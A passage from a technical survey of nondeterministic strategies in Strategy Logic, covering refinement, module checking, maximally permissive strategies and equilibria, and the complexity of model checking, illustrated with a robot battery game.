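$$\exists x\,\forall y\,(sys,x)(env,y)\,\varphi,$$

where $sys$ is the system, $env$ is its environment, and $\varphi$ can combine $E$ and $A$. For the battery game, take

$$\exists x\,\forall w\,(robot,x)(weather,w)\,(E G\,high\wedge E F\,low\wedge A G\,\neg flat).$$

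This adds safety to the earlier requirement that one outcome stay at High and another reach Low. The cautious strategy satisfies the combined requirement at High, whatever actions the weather permits.

The quantifier $\forall w$ also lets the weather narrow its own choices. At Low, $\exists x\,(robot,x)(E X\,high\wedge E X\,low)$ is true: the robot permits both actions, so it may rest or may work in mild weather. But

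$$\exists x\,\forall w\,(robot,x)(weather,w)(E X\,high\wedge E X\,low)$$

is false, because some strategy for the weather permits only harsh. A possibility that depends on the environment's cooperation therefore doesn't count.

Kupferman, Madhusudan and colleagues (2000), in *Open systems in reactive environments*, had already studied environments that can disable some of their own responses. De Giacomo and colleagues express the synthesis problem from that paper by replacing $\exists x$ with $\exists^d x$, which makes the system deterministic and lets only the environment permit several actions. The system cannot guarantee that two incompatible outcomes both remain possible, because only one play remains if the environment permits one response at a time.

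### Module checking

The environment's freedom is also important when the system is already built. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, in *Module checking*, distinguish closed systems, whose own state determines their behaviour, from open systems, whose behaviour depends on an environment. Ordinary model checking evaluates a formula over all possible runs at once, which amounts to assuming an environment that never rules anything out. Module checking requires the formula to be true for every way in which the environment might restrict its own choices. In SL≺ this is

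$$\forall y\,(env,y)\,\varphi.$$

The system has no strategy in this formula, so all its options remain.

A formula and its negation can both fail module checking. *On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014) gives the example of a cash machine where customers can deposit money, withdraw it or check their balance. Let $put$ be true when a customer makes a deposit. In the model as a whole, $E F\,put$ is true, because a deposit is possible. In module checking, $E F\,put$ fails because there might be an endless line of customers who never want to deposit anything. Its negation, $\neg E F\,put$, fails too, because other customers do make deposits.

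This test must include nondeterministic environments. When it is the customer's turn, the formula $A X\,put\vee A X\,\neg put$ is true for every customer who follows a deterministic strategy but false for one who permits both a deposit and a withdrawal. Jamroga and Murano prove that ATL* with its usual semantics cannot express module checking. It would need two features that SL≺ has, nondeterministic strategies and lasting commitment to them, so that nested formulas do not restore options that the environment has ruled out.

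### Unilateral forcing

A strategy may allow an outcome without letting the player choose it. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with two games in which the system and the environment each choose $a$ or $b$ once. The proposition $p$ is true at the start, and the choices determine whether it stays true forever or becomes false.

| Game | $p$ stays true when | $p$ becomes false when |
|---|---|---|
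| $G_1$ | the system chooses $a$ | the system chooses $b$ |
| $G_2$ | both choose the same action | they choose different actions |

When the system permits both actions, each game has an outcome that satisfies $G p$ and one that satisfies $F\neg p$, whatever the environment's strategy. In $G_1$ the system can decide which occurs. In $G_2$ it can do so only if the environment permits a single action and the system knows which. If the environment also permits both actions, neither of the system's actions guarantees either formula.

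De Giacomo and colleagues call the stronger ability unilateral forcing and define it as

$$Force(x,\psi)\;=\;\exists^d y\,\big(y\preceq x\wedge(sys,y)\,A\psi\big).$$

The player can force $\psi$ within $x$ if some deterministic refinement of $x$ guarantees $\psi$. The formula

$$\exists x\,(sys,x)\,\forall y\,(env,y)\,\big(Force(x,G p)\wedge Force(x,F\neg p)\big)$$

is true in $G_1$ and false in $G_2$. The refinement in $Force$ may depend on the environment's strategy $y$, because the formula chooses it afterwards. This gives the system no unfair advantage. One possible $y$ permits everything, and a refinement that guarantees $\psi$ against that strategy also guarantees it against any narrower one.

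In the battery game, with the robot as the system, the cautious strategy lets the robot force either $G\,high$ or $F\,low$ from High, whatever the weather. One deterministic refinement always rests, so the battery stays high. Another works at High and rests at Low, so the battery reaches Low at the first step.

No deterministic strategy for the robot leaves this choice. A deterministic strategy's only refinement is itself, so all its outcomes would have to satisfy both $G\,high$ and $F\,low$, which no play does.

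On its own, this requirement is weaker than it looks, because $x$ may permit every action. If it does, $Force(x,\psi)$ is true whenever the system can guarantee $\psi$, so the formula for $G_1$ and $G_2$ is equivalent to the ATL* formula $\langle\langle sys\rangle\rangle G p\wedge\langle\langle sys\rangle\rangle F\neg p$. The requirement is stronger when $x$ must also keep the system safe or leave the choice open throughout the play.

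### A safe strategy that can be refined at any time

De Giacomo and colleagues' main example of refinement during play is an electric truck. It carries rocks from point A, where workers cut them, to point B, where others use them. The stock at B must never run out. The truck should also be able to go and recharge at point C whenever it wants, without putting the stock at risk. The formula is

$$\exists x\,(truck,x)\,A G\,\big(\neg empty\wedge\exists y\,(y\preceq x\wedge(truck,y)\,A F\,reload)\big).$$

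After every history that $x$ allows, some refinement $y$ of $x$ takes the truck to C. All outcomes of $y$ from then on are also outcomes of $x$, so the stock still never runs out. Without the condition $y\preceq x$, the truck could reach C by a strategy that omits the deliveries.

The formula does not, however, require the truck to have a choice about recharging. A deterministic strategy that never lets the stock run out and repeatedly returns to C satisfies it, with $y$ equal to $x$. Such a strategy exists whenever the formula is true. The truck follows a refinement of $x$ that leads to C, takes one more step that $x$ permits, follows a new refinement that leads to C, and so on. The stock never runs out because the truck never leaves the outcomes of $x$. The formula is therefore true exactly when the truck can guarantee $G\neg empty\wedge G F\,reload$.

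To require a real option, one can add a refinement that declines it. In the battery game, with Low in place of recharging, this gives

$$\exists x\,(robot,x)\,A G\,\big(\neg flat\wedge\exists y\,(y\preceq x\wedge(robot,y)\,A F\,low)\wedge\exists z\,(z\preceq x\wedge(robot,z)\,A X G\,\neg low)\big).$$

The cautious strategy makes this formula true at High. After any history the strategy allows, the robot can refine the strategy so that the battery reaches Low, or so that the battery is never low after the present moment. No deterministic strategy makes the formula true at High, because its outcomes would have to both reach Low and avoid it. USL can express a similar requirement with its accumulating binder. In SL≺ a new binding replaces the old one, so each refinement has to appear explicitly in the formula.

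Zhu and De Giacomo develop the idea further in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2022). In their terms, a duty is a task that an agent must carry out, and a right is a task that it may choose to carry out, such as recharging a battery. The agent follows a strategy for its duty and can change that strategy during execution to exercise the right.

### Maximal permissiveness

If freedom is valuable, one may want a strategy that could not permit more without failing. Let $\varphi(x)$ be a condition on $x$. De Giacomo and colleagues define

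$$MaxPerm(x,\varphi)\;=\;\varphi(x)\wedge\forall y\,\big(x\prec y\to\neg\varphi(y)\big).$$

$MaxPerm(x,\varphi)$ means that the strategy $x$ satisfies the condition $\varphi$ and that no strategy that strictly extends $x$ under refinement does. For "never Flat", $\varphi(x)$ is $\forall w\,(robot,x)(weather,w)\,A G\,\neg flat$, and $\exists x\,MaxPerm(x,\varphi)$ is true when a maximally permissive safe strategy exists.

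De Giacomo and colleagues chose refinement over the two other measures in the literature, behaviour inclusion and penalties for blocked moves. Behaviour inclusion guarantees a maximal strategy only in safety games, as Bernet and colleagues proved, and numerical measures such as penalties quickly make Strategy Logic undecidable. De Giacomo and colleagues also argue that behaviour inclusion suits games between two opponents but not Strategy Logic, where the outcomes of a strategy depend on which player uses it and on which other players already have strategies. Refinement doesn't need this information because it compares two strategies as functions.

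#### A maximal strategy with one play

Refinement also compares strategies after histories they never reach. The following calculation shows that a maximally permissive strategy can leave its player no choice. The calculation is not in the paper by De Giacomo and colleagues, but it uses only their definitions.

Start at High with the objective "never Flat". Let the timid strategy permit only rest until the battery has been at Low, and permit everything after any history that contains Low:

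$$\sigma(h)=\begin{cases}\{rest\} & \text{if } h \text{ does not contain Low,}\\ \{rest,work\} & \text{if } h \text{ contains Low.}\end{cases}$$

Under this strategy the robot rests at High and never reaches Low. Its only outcome is High, High, High, …, which is safe.

Now suppose that $\tau$ strictly extends $\sigma$. Since the battery cannot go flat without first being low, $\sigma$ forbids actions only after histories made up entirely of Highs. So $\tau$ must permit work after some sequence of Highs. The robot can reach that point under $\tau$ by resting, because $\tau$ permits everything that $\sigma$ does. If it then works, the battery goes to Low. After this history $\sigma$ permits work, so $\tau$ does too. If the robot works again in harsh weather, the battery goes flat. So $\tau$ is not safe, and $\sigma$ is maximal.

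The cautious strategy, by contrast, is not maximal under refinement. It forbids work at Low, so it never reaches the history High, Low, Low, after which it permits only rest. Permitting work as well after this history gives a strict extension with the same outcomes.

| Strategy from High | Outcomes | Maximal under refinement | Most permissive under behaviour inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| timid | one | yes | no |
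| cautious | uncountably many | no | yes |
| cautious, but permitting everything after two Lows in a row | the same as cautious | yes | yes |

Behaviour inclusion gives the intuitive ranking, since the one play that the timid strategy allows is also an outcome of the cautious strategy.

#### Maximal strategies for other objectives

As in the battery example, every winning strategy has a maximal extension under refinement for any objective that all outcomes must satisfy. The extension permits every action after histories that the original strategy never reaches. After histories that the original strategy does reach, the extension adds an action if every new continuation the action makes possible satisfies the objective, whatever the players do later.

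The extended strategy still wins, since every play either remains an outcome of the original strategy or enters a part of the game where it cannot fail. It is also maximal, because adding any other action would let play reach a history from which it can fail, where the strategy already permits every action.

This makes refinement very different from behaviour inclusion for objectives such as "eventually Low". The previous section showed that no strategy from High is maximal under behaviour inclusion. Under refinement, the strategy that requires the robot to work immediately and permits every action after every other history is maximal, because any strict extension would have to permit rest at the start, and the robot could then rest forever. So for these objectives $\exists x\,MaxPerm(x,\varphi)$ is true whenever a winning strategy exists, and a witness may allow very few plays.

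#### Two ways to change the definition

One repair is to call a strategy $\tau$ at least as permissive as $\sigma$ if $\sigma(h)\subseteq\tau(h)$ for every history $h$ that $\sigma$ can reach, ignoring all other histories. The timid strategy is then strictly less permissive than the cautious one, and no safe strategy from High is strictly more permissive than the cautious one.

Zhu and De Giacomo's *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications* uses a definition that has the same effect here. It compares nondeterministic strategies by the sets of deterministic strategies that follow them, and a deterministic strategy has to comply only after histories that it can itself reach. For goals that must be reached in finite time, no single nondeterministic strategy covers all the deterministic winning strategies. Zhu and De Giacomo represent these winning strategies with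 two nondeterministic strategies, one that keeps the goal reachable and one that moves towards it, and a requirement to eventually switch from the first to the second.

The other repair keeps refinement but strengthens the condition that $x$ must satisfy. It requires $x$ to be safe after every history from which the robot can still be safe, including histories that $x$ never reaches:

$$A G\,\big(\exists y\,(robot,y)\,A G\,\neg flat\;\to\;(robot,x)\,A G\,\neg flat\big).$$

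If no player has a strategy at the start, the outer $A$ ranges over all plays of the game. The timid strategy fails this condition because it permits work after High, Low. The cautious strategy satisfies it, and every other strategy that satisfies it refines the cautious one, because none of them can permit work at Low.

Bernet and colleagues similarly require a winning strategy to win from every vertex where its player can win. This condition is enough for memoryless strategies. But a strategy with memory can permit only rest when play starts at Low and still permit work when play reaches Low later, so the condition has to cover histories as well as starting vertices.

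With either repair, a maximal strategy is no longer guaranteed to exist. For "eventually Low", one can again always permit another rest, so no strategy is maximal. Both repairs also require the formula to specify who uses the strategy, which De Giacomo and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their argument is a good reason to define $\preceq$ without mentioning players, but it is less convincing for maximally permissive synthesis, where the formula already names the system and the environment.

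### Maximally permissive Nash equilibria

De Giacomo and colleagues also apply maximal permissiveness to a whole group of players. Let $\mathbf{x}=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ contain one strategy for each player, and let $NE(\mathbf{x})$ mean that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This is the earlier Strategy Logic formula without its opening quantifiers and with $A\psi_i$ in place of each goal $\psi_i$, so a player succeeds only if all outcomes satisfy the goal, as in the qualitative equilibria of Griffith and Gunter. A tuple $\mathbf{y}$ is more permissive than $\mathbf{x}$, written $\mathbf{x}\prec\mathbf{y}$, if every $x_i$ refines $y_i$ and at least one of these refinements is strict. A maximally permissive equilibrium then exists if

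$$\exists\mathbf{x}\,\Big(NE(\mathbf{x})\wedge\forall\mathbf{y}\,\big(\mathbf{x}\prec\mathbf{y}\to\neg NE(\mathbf{y})\big)\Big).$$

(In the paper, both quantifiers range over deterministic strategies. One deterministic strategy can never strictly refine another, so the condition after $\forall\mathbf{y}$ would always be true and the formula would accept any deterministic equilibrium. The version here, with nondeterministic strategies, matches the stated aim.)

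An equilibrium can be maximally permissive because it guarantees no player's goal. In the earlier equilibrium of the matching game, both players permit both numbers. No tuple permits more, but neither player's goal is guaranteed.

Unreached histories cause the same problem here as in synthesis. Suppose the robot's goal is $G F\,low$, the weather's goal is $G F\,flat$, and play starts at High. The weather permits everything. The robot works at High and rests at Low as long as the battery alternates between the two, and permits everything after any other history. This is an equilibrium because the robot's goal is guaranteed and the weather cannot gain by switching strategies. It is also maximal. The weather already permits everything, and if the robot permitted any other action while the battery alternates, it could rest forever or drain the battery. Its goal would no longer be guaranteed,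 but it could restore the guarantee by switching strategies, so the new tuple would not be an equilibrium. The only outcome of this maximally permissive equilibrium is that the battery alternates between High and Low forever.

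## How a model checker decides these formulas and returns a strategy

A finite structure has finitely many memoryless strategies, so a program can decide whether one with certain properties exists by trying them all. There are infinitely many strategies with memory, so the algorithms for SLeRCN and SL≺ handle them by building finite automata, each of which represents a set of strategies.

### Trying every memoryless strategy

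Griffith and Gunter give a recursive procedure for SLeRCN with memoryless strategies. It takes a structure, a state, a formula and an assignment $\Gamma$ of strategies to variables, and it treats each kind of formula as follows:

- For a proposition, look up whether it is true at the state.
- For $\neg\varphi$ or $\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2$, evaluate the parts and combine the results.
- For $\exists x_a\,\varphi$, evaluate $\varphi$ with each memoryless strategy of player $a$ in turn until one makes it true.
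- For $x\sqsubseteq y$, check that $\Gamma(x)(q)\subseteq\Gamma(y)(q)$ at every state $q$.
- For $\psi(\zeta)$, remove every transition that the strategies in $\zeta$ do not permit, and check whether all remaining infinite paths satisfy $\psi$.

The last step is ordinary LTL model checking, which an existing program can do, because a memoryless strategy only restricts the actions available at each state. If $\psi$ contains formulas about strategies, which are not part of LTL, the procedure first evaluates each one at every state and replaces it with a new proposition that is true at exactly the same states.

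Take the earlier SLeRCN formula for a safe strategy that does not guarantee reaching Low but has a refinement that does:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(y\sqsubseteq x\wedge\forall w\,((G\neg flat)(x,w)\wedge\neg(F\,low)(x,w)\wedge(F\,low)(y,w))\big).$$

The robot has 27 memoryless strategies, which makes 729 pairs $(x,y)$. The refinement test leaves 125 of them, and for each of these the procedure goes through the weather's 27 strategies. One of the pairs consists of the cautious strategy as $x$ and, as $y$, the strategy that works at High and rests elsewhere. The weather has no influence on the transitions they leave at High and Low:

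| Strategy | Remaining transitions |
|---|---|
| $x$ | High → High, High → Low, Low → High |
| $y$ | High → Low, Low → High |

In the first structure, no path from High reaches Flat, and one path stays at High. In the second, every path from High reaches Low. The formula is therefore true at High. Five of the 729 pairs pass all the tests, and they differ only in what they permit at Flat.

The formula that requires safety and a real choice at High needs the replacement step because it contains $\neg(X\neg low)(x,w)$, which means that some outcome is at Low in the next step. Under the cautious strategy, this subformula is true only at High, and the corresponding one for $high$ is true at High and Low. After new propositions $p$ and $q$ replace these two subformulas, the LTL program checks $G(\neg flat\wedge(high\to p\wedge q))$, which is true on all remaining paths from High.

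A player with $m$ actions has at most $(2^m-1)^n$ memoryless strategies in a structure with $n$ states, so the number of assignments is exponential in the size of the structure and the number of variables. Griffith and Gunter store earlier results in a table to avoid recomputing them, and show that the procedure runs in exponential time.

The table saves time but takes exponential space. Without it, the procedure only has to store the strategies it is currently trying, each of which needs one entry per state. Model checking for LTL also takes only polynomial space, so the whole problem does too. This bound is better than exponential time, since every problem solvable in polynomial space is solvable in exponential time. It also fits the result of Laroussinie and Markey for memoryless strategy contexts. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026)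 cites the same complexity for a Strategy Logic with knowledge operators and memoryless strategies.

### Strategies as labelled trees

The answer for memoryless strategies may be wrong for strategies with memory. Consider

$$\exists x\,(robot,x)\,(E X\,high\wedge A G F\,low),$$

which requires that the robot may rest in the first round but is still certain to return to Low again and again. At High this is false for memoryless strategies, because one that permits rest at High also allows the robot to rest forever. With memory it is true. The robot can permit both actions in the first round and from then on only work at High and only rest at Low.

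To handle such strategies, the algorithms use the tree of all histories. Its root is the initial state, and the children of a history are the histories one step longer. For each variable $x$ and action $c$ there is a proposition $p^x_c$, which is true at a node $h$ if $x$ permits $c$ after $h$. The strategy just described gives these labels:

| History | $p^x_{rest}$ | $p^x_{work}$ |
|---|---|---|
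| High | true | true |
| High, High | false | true |
| High, Low | true | false |
| High, Low, Low | true | false |

The last history cannot occur under this strategy, but it still has a label, since a strategy permits some action after every history.

A strategy with certain properties exists if the tree has a labelling with the corresponding properties. The logic QCTL* can express that such a labelling exists. It adds a quantifier over propositions to CTL*, in which the path quantifiers E and A combine freely with temporal operators. The formula $\exists p\,\varphi$ is true if one can choose the nodes where $p$ is true so that $\varphi$ is true. Berthon and colleagues explain that if $p$ labelled the states of the structure instead of the nodes of the tree, the quantifier would range only over memoryless strategies.

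### Translating SL≺ into QCTL*

De Giacomo and colleagues translate each SL≺ formula $\varphi$ into a QCTL* formula $\varphi'$, using $f$ to record which variable each player currently follows.

| SL≺ | QCTL* |
|---|---|
| $\exists x\,\varphi$ | $\exists p^x_{c_1}\dots\exists p^x_{c_l}\,\big(A G\bigvee_c p^x_c\;\wedge\;\varphi'\big)$ |
| $\exists^d x\,\varphi$ | the same, with $A G\bigvee_c\big(p^x_c\wedge\bigwedge_{c'\neq c}\neg p^x_{c'}\big)$ as the first conjunct |
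| $x\preceq y$ | $A G\bigwedge_c\,(p^x_c\to p^y_c)$ |
| $(a,x)\varphi$ | $\varphi'$, with $f(a)=x$ from now on |
| $E\psi$ | $E\,(out_f\wedge\psi')$ |

The first row requires at least one permitted action after every history, and the second requires exactly one. Refinement means that $y$ permits every action that $x$ permits, at every node from the current one on. The formula $out_f$ is true on a path if the path follows the strategies in force:

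$$out_f\;=\;G\bigvee_{s\in S}\Big(p_s\wedge\bigvee_{c}\Big(\bigwedge_{a\in dom(f)}p^{f(a)}_{c_a}\;\wedge\;X\,p_{\delta(s,c)}\Big)\Big).$$

Here $p_s$ is a proposition that is true only at state $s$, $c$ ranges over joint choices, and $dom(f)$ is the set of players who have a strategy. So each transition to the next state must result from a joint choice in which every player with a strategy takes a permitted action.

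If only the robot has a strategy in the battery game, $out_f$ means that the following are true at every step:

- $high\to(p^x_{rest}\wedge X\,high)\vee(p^x_{work}\wedge X\,low)$
- $low\to(p^x_{rest}\wedge X\,high)\vee(p^x_{work}\wedge X(low\vee flat))$
- $flat\to X\,flat$

The formula about resting in the first round becomes

$$\exists p^x_{rest}\,\exists p^x_{work}\,\big(A G(p^x_{rest}\vee p^x_{work})\wedge E(out_f\wedge X\,high)\wedge A(out_f\to G F\,low)\big).$$

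### What the tree automata do

A tree automaton reads a labelled tree from the root. At each node, it sends copies of itself in new states to the children, depending on the label and its current state. Every state has a priority, and the automaton accepts the tree if it can make its choices so that every branch its copies follow satisfies the parity condition. Acceptance is therefore a parity game, in which one player makes the automaton's choices and the other picks which copy to follow.

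A nondeterministic tree automaton may have several options at a node, but each option sends exactly one copy to each child. An alternating automaton can also send several copies to the same child, and all of them must accept.

The algorithm works through the formula from the inside out. For each subformula, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the labellings that make the subformula true.

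- For $E\psi$ with $\psi$ in LTL, the automaton chooses a path and checks $\psi$ along it.
- For a negation, the algorithm swaps "and" with "or" in the transitions and adds 1 to every priority. The automaton stays the same size but usually becomes alternating.
- For a conjunction, the automaton starts one copy for each part, so it is alternating as well.
- For $\exists p\,\varphi$, the automaton no longer reads $p$ at a node but chooses whether $p$ is true there. This step, called projection, takes only linear time.

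Projection is correct only for nondeterministic automata. For example, $\exists x\,(robot,x)(E G\,high\wedge A F\,low)$ is false at High because no strategy can both let the robot rest forever and guarantee that it reaches Low. An alternating automaton starts one copy for each conjunct. If each copy could choose the labels itself, the first would choose labels that permit rest and the second would choose labels that forbid it, so both would accept even though their labels describe different strategies. The algorithm therefore first converts the alternating automaton into a nondeterministic one, whose single copy at each node must satisfy both conditions with the same label. This conversion, called simulation, can make the automaton exponentially larger.

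The computation grows when quantifiers alternate. A universal quantifier $\forall y$ is $\neg\exists y\,\neg$, and the outer negation leaves an alternating automaton. An existential quantifier in front of $\forall y$ then requires another conversion to a nondeterministic automaton, and the automaton being converted may already be exponentially large. Consecutive existential quantifiers need only one conversion, because projection leaves the automaton nondeterministic.

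Griffith and Gunter build the automata directly from SLeRCN formulas, without QCTL*. Each label in their trees also includes the current state of the game. They then combine the automaton for the whole formula with one that accepts only the correct tree for the structure, and check whether the result accepts any tree.

### Counting the conversions

Berthon and colleagues define the simulation depth of a formula as the largest number of nested conversions in this construction. De Giacomo and colleagues add a rule for refinement. The rules determine a number $k$ and the type of the resulting automaton.

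| Formula | $k$ | Type |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ or $x\preceq y$ | 0 | nondeterministic |
| $\neg\varphi$ | same as $\varphi$ | alternating |
| $\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2$ | the larger of the two | nondeterministic if both are |
| $(a,x)\varphi$ | same as $\varphi$ | same as $\varphi$ |
| $E\psi$, with $\psi$ in LTL | 0 | nondeterministic |
| other $E\psi$ | the largest among the state formulas in $\psi$ | alternating |
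| $\exists x\,\varphi$ | same as $\varphi$, plus 1 if $\varphi$ is alternating | nondeterministic |

Refinement has depth 0 because a two-state deterministic automaton can check it. The automaton stays in the first state while the labels are correct and moves to the second, rejecting state if there is a violation.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that model checking SL≺ is $(k+1)$-EXPTIME-complete for formulas of depth at most $k$, meaning that it takes $(k+1)$-fold exponential time and that this is optimal in the worst case. (The additional exponential comes from turning temporal formulas into automata.)

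As an example, take the battery version of the truck formula, in which the robot must stay safe and always be able to refine its strategy so that it reaches Low:

$$\exists x\,(robot,x)\,A G\,\big(\neg flat\wedge\exists y\,(y\preceq x\wedge(robot,y)\,A F\,low)\big).$$

| Subformula | $k$ | Type |
|---|---|---|
| $(robot,y)\,A F\,low$ | 0 | alternating |
| $y\preceq x\wedge(robot,y)\,A F\,low$ | 0 | alternating |
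| $\exists y\,(\dots)$ | 1 | nondeterministic |
| $\neg flat\wedge\exists y\,(\dots)$ | 1 | alternating |
| $(robot,x)\,A G\,(\dots)$ | 1 | alternating |
| the whole formula | 2 | nondeterministic |

The depth is 2, so the bound is triply exponential time.

Without the condition $y\preceq x$, the formula would be easier to check. The inner formula would be $\exists y\,(robot,y)\,A F\,low$, which assigns the robot a new strategy before $A$ quantifies over outcomes, so its truth would depend only on the current state. Berthon and colleagues evaluate such subformulas first and replace them with propositions. The inner formula has depth 1, and so does the outer formula once a proposition replaces the inner one, so the bound falls to doubly exponential time. With $y\preceq x$, the inner formula depends on $x$ and can't be replaced this way, even though the refinement condition itself takes little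 computation to check.

Griffith and Gunter obtain an $(r+1)$-fold exponential time bound for checking an SLeRCN formula, where $r$ is its quantifier rank, the largest number of nested quantifiers. The SLeRCN formula that the memoryless procedure checked has rank 3, so its bound is fourfold exponential. The corresponding SL≺ formula has depth only 2, because $\exists x$ and $\exists y$ share a conversion, so its bound is triply exponential. Griffith and Gunter suggest a similar improvement, treating consecutive quantifiers of the same kind as one. They also suggest building determinism into the labels, as De Giacomo and colleagues do for $\exists^d$, instead of expressing it with another quantifier.

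Griffith and Gunter do not prove a matching lower bound. The lower bound for SL≺ holds without the refinement operator, so adding the operator doesn't make model checking harder as measured by simulation depth.

### How hard the individual problems are

De Giacomo and colleagues apply their theorem to the problems expressed in SL≺ in the previous section. In the table, 2EXPTIME means doubly exponential time, and the other class names follow the same pattern. A bound is tight if no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

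| Problem | Depth | Upper bound | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis for an LTL goal | 1 | 2EXPTIME | yes |
| Synthesis for a CTL* goal, also with reactive environments | 2 | 3EXPTIME | yes |
| Module checking for CTL* | 1 | 2EXPTIME | yes |
| Safe strategy that can always be refined to reach a second goal | 2 | 3EXPTIME | no |
| Maximally permissive strategy for an LTL goal | 2 | 3EXPTIME | no |
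| Maximally permissive strategy for a CTL* goal | 3 | 4EXPTIME | unknown |
| Maximally permissive Nash equilibrium with LTL goals | 3 | 4EXPTIME | unknown |

For the truck formula, De Giacomo and colleagues mention a simpler procedure that takes singly exponential time. The equivalence in the previous section allows a faster one, because it turns the problem into a repeated-reachability game within the safe states. An algorithm can solve such a game in polynomial time if a table lists the transitions.

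For an LTL goal, deciding whether a maximally permissive strategy exists takes only doubly exponential time, as for ordinary synthesis, because such a strategy exists whenever a winning strategy does, as shown earlier. For CTL* goals, De Giacomo and colleagues conjecture that fourfold exponential time is necessary, because the problem is already 3EXPTIME-complete when the strategy need not be maximal. The bound for equilibria also holds for the corrected formula in the previous section, whose quantifiers range over nondeterministic strategies.

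### Returning a strategy

When a formula begins with $\exists x$, the model checker can also return a strategy for $x$. Before the last projection, the automaton is nondeterministic and still reads the labels for $x$. The formula is true if this automaton accepts some labelling, and the model checker searches for one by solving a parity game on a finite graph. At each position, player 0 chooses a set of permitted actions and a transition of the automaton, and player 1 chooses the next state of the structure.

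If player 0 can win, a memoryless strategy is enough. It assigns one set of permitted actions to each position, which consists of a state of the structure and a state of the automaton. The result is a strategy for the original game with finite memory, where the memory is the automaton's state. For the formula that lets the robot rest in the first round and requires it to keep returning to Low, one possible result is this:

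| Memory | State | Permitted actions | Next memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | High | rest, work | later |
| later | High | work | later |
| later | Low | rest | later |

The strategy can permit any action at Flat, because the robot never reaches that state. A strategy that allows five rests before the first work also satisfies the formula, and the algorithm may return either strategy. An engineer who wants the more permissive one has to require it in the formula.

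Strategies for variables deeper in the formula may depend on the history or on other players' strategies. In the truck formula, $x$ is a single strategy, but its refinement $y$ can differ after every history. Finding $y$ is easier once the model checker has found $x$. One restricts the structure to what $x$ permits, keeping track of $x$'s memory, and then solves a reachability game from the current position.

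### Players who do not see the whole state

So far, every player has seen the current state. In the logic of Berthon and colleagues, each strategy quantifier comes with an observation that determines which states are indistinguishable. The strategy must permit the same actions after any two histories that have the same length and are indistinguishable at every step.

If the robot has a broken gauge and can't distinguish High from Low, it can't use the cautious strategy, because that strategy permits work after High, High but not after High, Low. Starting at High, the robot can instead permit both actions in odd-numbered rounds and only rest in even-numbered rounds. This is safe because the battery is always high after a round of rest.

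The robot has to rest in the second round even if it rested in the first, since histories do not include its own actions. If it could remember them, it could permit both actions after it rested and only resting after it worked, which would allow every outcome of the cautious strategy. This memory matters because the strategy permits several actions, whereas a player who follows a deterministic strategy can work out their own past actions from the strategy. Berthon and colleagues note that players who remember their actions can be modeled by storing the last joint choice in the state.

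Model checking is undecidable in general when players have imperfect information, even if the only question is whether two players can together reach a state where $p$ is true. Berthon and colleagues prove that it is decidable for hierarchical instances, in which each quantifier observes at least as much as the quantifiers outside it. These instances can model an agent that gains access to more data as it is promoted through security levels, but not a controller that loses a sensor and has to switch to a strategy with less information.

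The hierarchy is necessary because the algorithm can remove information from the tree but can't restore it. Before the projection for a quantifier, the algorithm removes everything that the strategy can't observe. Histories that look alike then share a node, so the strategy permits the same actions after them. The algorithm works from the inside out, so the inner quantifiers must observe at least as much as the outer ones. Removing information also makes the automaton alternating, so a change of observation can add 1 to the simulation depth. With depth measured in this way, the problem is again $(k+1)$-EXPTIME-complete.

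Knight and Maubert let strategies use full information. A formula can then use operators for players' knowledge to require that a strategy depend only on what a player observes. They do not give a model-checking algorithm for the resulting logic. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, use deterministic strategies and express imperfect information by comparing plays. If two plays look the same to a player, the player's strategy must choose the same action in both. Model checking their logic is undecidable in general, but they identify a decidable fragment and implement an algorithm for it in the tool HyMASMC.

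### Tools

Neither Griffith and Gunter nor De Giacomo and colleagues report an implementation. The available tools for strategy logics use deterministic strategies. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first model checker for full ATL* and lists tools for related logics: MCMAS for ATL, MCMAS-SLK for Strategy Logic and MCMAS-SL[1G] for its single-goal fragment. It pairs MCMAS-SLK with the non-elementary complexity of Strategy Logic, but that complexity is for strategies with memory, and the tool handles memoryless ones. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) also cites EVE, which analyses equilibria, and PRISM-games, which covers games with chance.

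ATL\*AS checks whether deterministic strategies exist, but part of its algorithm computes sets of permitted actions. For plays that end after finitely many steps, the algorithm reduces the problem to a safety game and solves it with the same shrinking computation as for "always" in ATL. The joint actions it finds in the last round are those that the most permissive strategy for the coalition as a whole allows. The algorithm uses these actions only to check that each state has at least one, and then returns the set of states.

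Tools that compute shields return sets of permitted actions. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines one kind of shield as a function from histories to sets of actions, the same form as a nondeterministic strategy. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes shields for systems with both continuous and discrete behaviour. The paper also names Tempest as a tool for discrete systems and Uppaal Tiga as a tool for timed games.

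Other programs compute permitted sets for probabilistic systems. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) considers systems whose transition probabilities are known only to within a range. It uses mixed-integer linear programming to find a memoryless strategy that permits as many actions as possible while meeting its specification for all probabilities in those ranges, and tests the method in four domains. In all these cases the user specifies an objective for one controller. None of the tools checks formulas that quantify over nondeterministic strategies and compare them by refinement.

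## Obstruction logic and social laws, where someone else sets the permitted moves

So far, the player who follows a nondeterministic strategy has usually also chosen it, but one party can also choose the strategy that another follows. For example, a network defender can close some of an attacker's routes, and a regulator can forbid some of a factory's actions. The attacker and the factory still choose among the remaining options.

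### The demon and the traveller

*Obstruction Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and Malvone, 2023) describes a two-player game on a transition system in which every edge $e$ has a cost $C(e)$, a positive integer. At each step, the demon disables some of the edges that leave the current state. The traveller then moves along one of the remaining edges, and the disabled edges become available again.

Let $R(s)$ be the set of edges out of $s$. A demon with budget $n$ follows an $n$-strategy, a function $D$ such that for every history $h$

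$$D(h)\subsetneq R(last(h))\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{e\in D(h)}C(e)\leq n.$$

The first condition leaves the traveller at least one edge. The budget applies to each step separately, so the demon can't save it up. Formulas have the grammar

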